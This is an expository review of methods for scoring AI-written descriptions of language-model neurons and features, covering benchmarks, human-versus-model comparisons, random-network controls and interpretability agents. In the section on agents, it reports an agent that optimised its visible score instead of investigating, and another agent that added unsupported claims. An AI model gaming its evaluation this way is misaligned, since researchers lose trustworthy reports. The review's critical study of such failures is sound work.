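Detection, fuzzing and simulation expose different faults in a description. Delphi described one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B as verbs linking a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in nearly every sentence and the description did not specify the context. A description of another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which requires predicting exactly which pieces of an address activate the feature.

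Paulo and colleagues estimate that checking descriptions of 100,000 features costs $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 for a million features, so even with the new tests, checking a description costs roughly 30 times as much as writing it.

The choice of passages also changes the description. Given only the strongest activations of one feature, the explainer described the concept of a buffer. A sample from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the wider sample led to a worse description, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

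Paulo and colleagues also compared descriptions by different writers. The table gives median scores, with the human figures based on 100 features.

| Writer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

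The two larger models match the person on fuzzing and detection but trail on simulation, so whether models had caught up by 2024 depends on the test. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59), so the ratings do not clearly show whether models had caught up.

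Scores depended more on what was being described than on who wrote the description. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions, those of SAE features in Gemma 2 9B scored 0.76 on fuzzing, while those of Gemma's neurons scored 0.62 at best.

### An expert who could see the score

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, ran a closer contest between a tool and a person. They again used neurons and simulation scores. Their main idea was to generate many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, five descriptions by the same explainer model scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best identified word fragments such as the "ab" in "stab", while the others guessed at technical terms or questions of reliability.

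They sampled 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and trained the model further on the best ones. The improved explainer then wrote 25 candidates for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons, treating positive and negative activations separately. Simulating activations with a large model would have been too slow for so many candidates, so they trained a small model to predict them directly. The work cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

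Four human experts each described a few neurons, and the one with the highest scores, an author of the study, then described 100. This expert saw the same excerpts as the explainer, could check each description's score and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. On new excerpts, the tool's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55, and the tool scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

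The simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the tool's own, which could have favoured the tool. With an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator, the tool's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38, and the human average fell to 0.34. The tool scored higher on 65 neurons, and its lead was smaller but still statistically significant. Because the same descriptions score so differently with different simulators, the 0.61 cannot be compared with the 0.15 that Bills and colleagues obtained.

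The tool also chose from 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three. The comparison is a fair test of which method produces the higher-scoring description, but it is weaker evidence on whether the explainer understands a neuron better than the expert does. Both described mostly the strongest activations, because the scoring used 20 top-activating excerpts for every five random ones.

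### Agents that test their descriptions

Delphi and the Transluce tool write descriptions from examples, without running experiments. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked in the Fall 2025 cohort of the AI safety mentoring programme SPAR, tested whether experiments help and reported their work on the forum LessWrong. They first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B by hand. They required each description to cover most of the feature's activations in one or two sentences, stay accurate on edge cases, set clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

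Nineteen of the 50 (38%) failed. Because the sample is small, the failure rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%.

| Fault | Descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that obscure the main pattern |
| Describes the input when the feature concerns the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a word related to applications |
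| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that a person put in 14 |

They then built an interpretability agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent can sample weak as well as strong activations and see which output tokens a feature promotes. It can also write sentences that should or should not activate the feature and test whether they do, or steer the model being studied by amplifying the feature while that model writes. Investigating a feature costs between $0.39 and $1.70, thousands of times what Paulo and colleagues paid for a description.

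The researchers compared the agent with both Delphi and human experts on 27 features. The experts could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The embedding score, third in the table, measures whether a description is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't.

| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
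|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's summary lists a score of 58% for the experts, compared with 82% and 84%, but 58% is only their detection score. The gap between the averages is still 14 to 16 points.

The agent corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns connected with television. However, the agent could see its score while it worked, and it often tried to raise the score instead of investigating. For one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its answer 45 times for a gain of 2%. It seldom steered the model, because knowing a feature's effect on the output does not raise a detection or fuzzing score. As the researchers revised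 its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that all three methods may be near the limit of how well the features can be described, since many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description. They call the evidence for this weak, and in their own results a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the limit. They do show that some features are harder to describe than others. The best score any method achieved averaged 91.6% for features that respond mainly to one token and 76.7% for the most diffuse ones.

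*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports better results from an agent that keeps several competing descriptions of a feature. For each description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, looks at where the leading ones are weakest, and writes a revision. If quite different descriptions do about equally well at the end, the agent reports the feature as polysemantic.

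Each revised description was compared with the same language model's initial description, written from examples alone. The revised description ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the Claude figure comes from only 60 features.

These percentages are less impressive because the original description was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Revisions of one description tend to be similar, which lowers that figure, and if all four were identical, they would beat the original only half the time. The result for GPT-4o mini could therefore be close to chance, and the results for the stronger models may or may not be better than chance. The agent also revised its descriptions to do well on the same measures later used to rank them.

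Individual cases are more persuasive. One Gemma-2 feature was first described as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. By testing, the agent caught an error in this description that a careful person would want to catch. All four revisions specified that the text had to be in informal French.

### Why did the experts score so low?

One explanation for the human scores is that the tools have caught up with people. Transluce's study is the best evidence for this, because its expert was trying to get a high score, could see that score, and still did worse than the tool. The trend also fits, since GPT-4 did worse than contractors in 2023, and a year later much cheaper models equalled or beat people on most of the tests.

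But the tools' progress cannot explain the experts' low scores in the Gemma-2-2B study. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, a person scored 0.75 on fuzzing, level with the models, while these experts averaged 0.59 with better equipment. The features and the scorer were different, which may explain part of the gap. The experts were also writing for a different purpose. They had investigated weak activations, which make up more than 98% of all activations and are much noisier than strong ones. They also included exceptions and conditions in their descriptions.

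The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, applied those conditions poorly. For one feature, Delphi's description was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates it. That description scored 59%. The scorer probably failed to apply the extra detail, since it is hard to see how that detail could make the description so much worse. EleutherAI had warned in 2024 that people do not always write with fuzzing and detection in mind, and that descriptions people find good may need other measures.

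The scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The incorrect items had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for the correct ones. Given the number of marks on the incorrect items, a rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838, so a score that high alone is little evidence that a description is good. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings are wrong.

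None of this proves that the experts' descriptions were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by the criteria the experts were trying to meet, along with some manual tests, and report no blind comparison. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates in GPT-4's most confident descriptions, but those errors don't show how good the experts' descriptions are. Using human judges is not an easy solution either, because *Beyond Top Activations* finds that crowdsourced evaluations are noisy and expensive, and usually cover only the inputs that activate a component most.

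The evidence suggests that language models can summarise the text that strongly activates a neuron or feature about as well as a person who spends a few minutes on it, and they can do this for hundreds of thousands of neurons or features. The comparisons do not show that they match what an expert can learn by experimenting, because detection and fuzzing scores barely reflect that knowledge. For example, an expert worked out that one Gemma-2-2B feature predicts a word related to applications, but this explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%.

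Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues proposed a separate test for such features, which amplifies a feature and checks whether a scorer can connect its description with the text the model then writes. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test.

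## Does a high score mean that a description is true?

A description such as "song titles" can imply three things about a neuron: that song titles activate it, that nothing else does, and that it affects the model's output in a related way, perhaps by making the model write about music. Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores combine the first two and do not measure the neuron's effect on the output.

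A score can miss a lot. In an invented example, a neuron is active on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, and 400 passages mention a song title.

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a song title | 300 | 100 |
| Does not | 700 | 98,900 |

Precision is the share of song-title passages that activate the neuron, 300/400 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the neuron's active passages that mention a song title, 300/1,000 = 0.30. The F1 score combines the two:

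F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.43

Now suppose the neuron's strongest activations are all on song titles, and a tester checks the description on the five strongest passages and five random ones. The description is wrong about 800 of the 100,000 passages, so the random five include a mistake only about 4% of the time. Otherwise the description looks perfect, even though it misses 70% of the passages that activate the neuron. Its overall accuracy is 99.2%, so that measure would not reveal the problem either.

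### New text, new meaning

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked what particular songs mean. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest activations came from sentences about historical events that began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they came from descriptions of people pulling documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each dataset on its own would have supported a different, confident description of the neuron.

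To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% |

Neurons looked no more meaningful than random directions, and the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest along a direction form a different group of neighbours in each dataset.

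Some of the structure did carry over between datasets. The researchers counted the neuron–word pairs in which the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Neuron 221 may also really respond to songs, dates and pockets, in which case "song meanings" is correct but incomplete, and only text from other datasets would reveal what it leaves out.

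### Checking the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, sampled from those whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether they activated the neuron. The researchers also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered it.

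Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, with an F1 of 0.56. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a score of 0.95 was no better evidence of accuracy than a score of 0.8. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, which penalizes a description meant only for strong activations when it misses weak ones. Even so, descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so most of GPT-4's descriptions captured something real about their neurons.

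The wording of a description can also make it hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", predicted a response to question marks.

Some scoring formulas are worse than others at catching such errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 formulas in two ways, starting each time with correct labels marking the inputs that contain a neuron's concept. One test deleted half the labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows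 how often several of the formulas did.

| Measure | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Only five measures passed, including F1, correlation and cosine similarity. The simulation score is a correlation, but Bills and colleagues calculated it on a mixture of the strongest and random excerpts, and that version failed. Balanced accuracy, the usual summary of detection and fuzzing, also failed, because a description of a rare concept can be far too broad and still score well. Suppose "quoted phrases" fits all 1,000 passages that activate the invented neuron and 1,000 that don't. Half of the description's predictions of activity are wrong, but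 it correctly excludes 98,000 of the 99,000 inactive passages, so its balanced accuracy is 0.995.

Newer tools have not escaped the problem. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace the single score with four:

- **Clarity:** whether a language model can use the description to write sentences that activate the feature.
- **Responsiveness:** whether passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than passages that do not.
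- **Purity:** whether the strongest activations are confined to passages that contain the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Puri and colleagues applied these scores to descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B neurons written by Transluce's tool, which had beaten a human expert on simulation scores. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were barely better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. They suggest that training the explainer on simulation scores led it to produce descriptions that fall short on the other qualities. They did not apply the same test to the expert's descriptions, so it is unclear whether those would have scored higher.

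The separate scores also help show what is wrong with a description. One SAE feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because ordinary sentences about belts did not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity stayed high because the description was close to the real concept.

### Effects on the output

A neuron can be active whenever a year appears even if the model doesn't use that neuron to work with years. Huang and colleagues tested for this with activation patching. They ran a model on "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

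They found no task on which patching a single neuron had this kind of effect, so they patched groups, choosing the neurons whose descriptions matched a concept with the highest scores. On most tasks, these groups did about as well as random ones. Groups of neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The model evidently had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to them. The failure of every single-neuron test also suggests that part of the problem is describing neurons one at a time.

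One remedy is to show the explainer model what a feature does as well as what activates it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's own direction v:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and w has one entry per token. The explainer receives the tokens with the highest and lowest entries. TokenChange instead amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the tokens whose logits change most. VocabProj takes one matrix multiplication, whereas the usual method searches a large dataset for activating examples.

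Input-based and output-based descriptions can complement each other. For example, one feature is active on sentences about business and financial competition, and it promotes words related to war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. When the researchers compared the two kinds of description for 100 features by hand, 41% of the pairs were similar. In 23% the descriptions complemented each other, in another 23% the output-based one was more general, and in 13% they had no clear connection.

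Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions predict a feature's effect on the model's output. They amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing right. Output-based descriptions usually did better on this test than descriptions based on activating examples, which usually did better on a test of which inputs activate the feature. Combinations of all three methods were generally best on both. The best results on the output test were only about 66% for features of the residual stream and 45% to 50% for features of MLP layers, so a large share of features had no description that predicted their effect.

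Output-based descriptions can also help researchers find activating inputs that a dataset lacks. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features that had seemed "dead", meaning that no known text activated them, and wrote prompts from their output tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Such input is unusual, so these features may do little in ordinary text. Output-based methods also work poorly for features that a list of tokens cannot describe, such as one that tracks position.

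A description can also draw on the network's weights. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, work with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP layer computes. In a transcoder, the influence of an earlier feature i on a later feature j is roughly

activation of i × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. The activation depends on the input, but the product in brackets is fixed by the weights. The first of their two tools, WeightLens, looks for tokens and earlier features with unusually strong fixed connections to a feature. It then runs each candidate token through the model and keeps those that activate the feature. This needs neither a dataset nor an explainer model.

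WeightLens found valid descriptions for 59% of features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions scored at least as well as descriptions from activating examples on clarity and responsiveness, but lower on purity, probably because many features also depend on context that a list of tokens leaves out. Where WeightLens failed, descriptions from activating examples were also poor.

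The second tool, CircuitLens, accounts for context by tracing which earlier tokens contributed to an activation through the attention heads. One Gemma feature's strong activations had no clear pattern, but the contributing tokens showed that it responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks with words such as "the", "this" or "former". Another feature activates on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases like "based on". CircuitLens still relies on an explainer model, and it works better with more text.

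Both tools scored low on faithfulness, as did the methods they were compared with. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because other features can compensate when one is changed, and suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits. Their explanation is plausible, given the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but most of these descriptions still lack good causal support.

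### Networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to run the same tools on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

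The researchers trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three kinds of random model. One was Pythia before its first training step. The other two replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable identity. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection.

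In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control was close to chance. The gap narrowed as model size increased.

The descriptions could still be true. A random network gives the same token the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "papers", and "the word 'papers'" is then a true description. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for how structure in the input survives a random network. If an input x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sum with different directions. Their experiments on small random networks with nonlinear layers suggested that such networks might even make the data look sparser. A high score can therefore reflect structure in the text that the network merely passes along.

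A different measurement did separate the models. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share pₜ of its activation that fell on each token t, and from that the entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and their descriptions got worse as the variety of tokens increased. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, and claim only that an average score cannot show it.

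Other methods separate trained models from random ones more easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's activations, without an SAE. Its scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions of them. None of 175 features reached its threshold of 0.75 in two of the random models, but 11 did in the third. The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between token embeddings, which fits Heap and colleagues' explanation.

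A control can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomly chose and froze either the directions that the features write or the directions that they read, then trained the rest. A milder version let the written directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. Their scores were also close for identifying known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for making targeted changes to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

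These SAEs were only partly random, since each could still learn a good deal. The result casts doubt on the features more than on the descriptions, because a description may fit an SAE feature well even if the model itself has no such feature. In a related experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features occurred more often than others, to a realistic degree, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while still explaining 71% of the variance in the data.

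The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds two qualifications. The test of targeted changes was informative at only one of the three layers studied, because ordinary and handicapped SAEs both scored near 0.5 at the other two. Also, SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than ordinary ones on a test by Makelov and colleagues that uses a few features to control the IOI circuit. More demanding causal tests can therefore detect learning that description scores miss.

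### What a credible score needs

A credible score has to come from text that the explainer has not seen, preferably from several datasets. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores descriptions of individual weights and counts a score of 0.75 or more as interpretable. Its baseline picks passages at random and can score at most 0.5 in this set-up. When the researchers scored the descriptions again on new text, the scores fell towards the baseline more for ordinary dense models than for models with few non-zero weights.

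The test passages should cover weak as well as strong activations and include near misses, such as "Thursday" for a neuron that responds to "Wednesday". An evaluation should report precision and recall separately, or combine them in a measure such as F1 that falls when either is poor.

Scoring also needs to be repeated under different conditions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the description, and found that these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than changing the SAE did. A small difference in score between two SAEs, or between two description methods, means little unless it persists when these choices change.

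Any claim that a feature reflects something the model learned needs a comparison with a random network and with a partly random SAE. A claim about the output needs an intervention, which should be compared with intervening on similar components as well as with no intervention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives a workable design. It changes a group of features that share a label, for instance to swap one US state for another in a question about capitals. It then repeats the intervention with the same number of random features from the same layers, so that the main difference is whether the features match the concept.

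## Can AI agents reproduce published circuit analyses?

Wang and colleagues worked out how 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small share a task, which involves much more than describing one feature. They formed hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish between them. An automated tool has to choose its own experiments to do the same.

### MAIA, an agent for image networks

An early tool of this kind was MAIA, which studies networks that process images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), introduced it. The agent is GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. It writes short Python programs, each of which runs an experiment on the network. After each experiment, it examines the results, revises its hypotheses and writes the next program, until it is ready to answer the user's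 question.

The programs can use four main kinds of tool:

- A search returns the 15 photographs in a large collection, ImageNet, that activate a neuron most strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted.
- An image generator makes new test pictures from written prompts.
- An image editor changes one thing in a picture, for instance replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the current hypotheses, describes what a set of pictures has in common.

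MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* gives the example of a neuron whose most activating photographs showed people in formal dress, with close-ups of chins and necks. The neuron might have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA edited a picture of a face to add a bow tie, and the activation rose. Top-activating photographs alone could not have settled the question, because the chins and ties nearly always appeared together.

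The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three image networks and compared it with MILAN, the 2022 system that describes each neuron in a phrase based on examples alone. On a quarter of the neurons, they also compared it with eight interpretability researchers who had the same tools and instructions as MAIA. These eight took a median of seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for the hardest.

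To score the descriptions, GPT-4 used each one to write prompts for seven pictures that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated pictures. Each neuron had three descriptions, which made 42 prompts. For each description, a second copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The table shows the average activation on the best-fitting pictures, where higher is better.

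| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks. MIT CSAIL describes MAIA as often on par with the researchers, which is fair for CLIP, but the researchers did better on ResNet-152. The researchers' reported average for DINO also looks too low. Weighting the paper's results for each DINO layer by the number of neurons gives the researchers an average of about 2.8, well above MAIA's 1.93.

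MAIA also described 85 artificial "neurons" that the researchers had built from an object detector so that the right answers were known. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Paid judges compared pairs of descriptions against the right answer. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human experts' 53% of the time. But they preferred the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time, so the evidence does not put MAIA clearly ahead of people here either.

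One experiment tested whether MAIA's conclusions were useful. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures in which each of four dog breeds tended to appear against its own background. When they changed the backgrounds, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time. MAIA was not told which backgrounds went with which breeds. It examined 50 of the classifier's neurons and picked 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed whatever the background. A simple classifier that used only those 22 neurons reached 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for one that used 22 neurons chosen from the same data by a standard statistical method.

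MAIA had two persistent faults. Its image tools sometimes failed to draw what it requested, which led it to wrong conclusions. It also tended to stop testing too early. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any photograph had, then described the neuron in terms of that scene without testing anything else. MIT CSAIL concluded that MAIA still needed human supervision.

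Later systems kept MAIA's design but used different models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted MAIA's tools for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *AnyBottle* (2026) used a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, with an instruction to conclude after 25 rounds.

### An agent for circuits

Haklay and colleagues, who include several of MAIA's creators, applied the same idea to circuits in language models. A person supplies the task, 20 example prompts and the list of components in the circuit. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, studies the components one at a time. It can use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, either on the prompts it was given or on new ones it writes. The attention tool leaves out the start-of-text marker, which often receives a lot of attention, and rescales the remaining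 weights. A fourth tool numbers the tokens in a prompt so the agent can run its experiments at the right positions.

The agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for 10 of the prompts. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and proposes experiments with a reason for each. Its instructions require some patching. When it settles on an explanation, it writes a description of the component in one to three sentences, with a summary of the evidence. Claude then sorts the components into groups with similar descriptions and describes each group, without running more experiments.

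One run on head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit, shows what the agent does well and badly. In the first results, the head attended from the final "to" to the person who was not giving anything. When Gregory was the giver, for example, it put a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph". The agent suggested five explanations, including that the head might attend to the recipient of a gift, to anyone who was not acting, or to a name near the start of the sentence. To distinguish between them, it wrote prompts that replaced "gave" with verbs such as "talked to", reversed the order of the two names, or included three people.

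The agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the recipient of an action by attending to the person who has not yet acted, and that it makes that person's name more likely in the output. Patching lowered the right answer's probability by between 0.08 and 0.16, which supports the claim about the output. But the agent wrongly credited the head with identifying the recipient. According to Wang and colleagues, head 9.9 copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer it away from the repeated one. An agent that studies one head at a time can easily attribute the result of the whole circuit to its last part.

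The agent also reported that the head encodes position rather than identity, because patching did not transfer particular names. This claim conflicts with Wang and colleagues' calculation of what the head writes for a given name. The agent added, without evidence, that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense".

### Scoring agreement

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether the agent would reach the same conclusions as six published analyses that describe groups of components. The last column of the table shows the accuracy a system would get by always naming the largest group, calculated from the number of components in each published group.

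| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

The first task uses 18 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, leaving out the eight backup name movers. In the acronym task, the model completes "CE" with "O" after reading "Chief Executive Officer". In the coloured-objects task, the prompt lists several objects with their colours, and the model has to give the colour of one. In entity tracking, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the contents of one box.

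GPT-5 acts as the judge. It reads one of the agent's descriptions and chooses the published description that matches it best. Three measures of accuracy follow from this:

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose own descriptions GPT-5 matches to the right published group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** uses the descriptions of the agent's groups. It takes the share of components in each group that GPT-5 assigns correctly, then averages over the groups.
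- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions and needs no judge. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whichever way makes the most components agree, and reports the share that do.

An invented example separates the last two. Suppose the published groups are name movers A, B and C, S-inhibition heads D and E, and previous-token head F. The agent's groups are {A, B, D}, {C, E} and {F}, and GPT-5 matches them to name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads. Cluster functionality accuracy is

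(2/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.72

and component assignment accuracy is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. If the agent had described its first group as suppressing attention to the subject, GPT-5 would have matched that group to the S-inhibition heads. Only D would then be correct in the first group, and cluster functionality accuracy would fall to 0.61. Component assignment accuracy would stay at 0.67, because the groups themselves had not changed.

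Haklay and colleagues ran each component analysis three times and repeated the grouping five times for each run. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. It scored fairly high on the accuracy measures but did not consistently match the published analyses.

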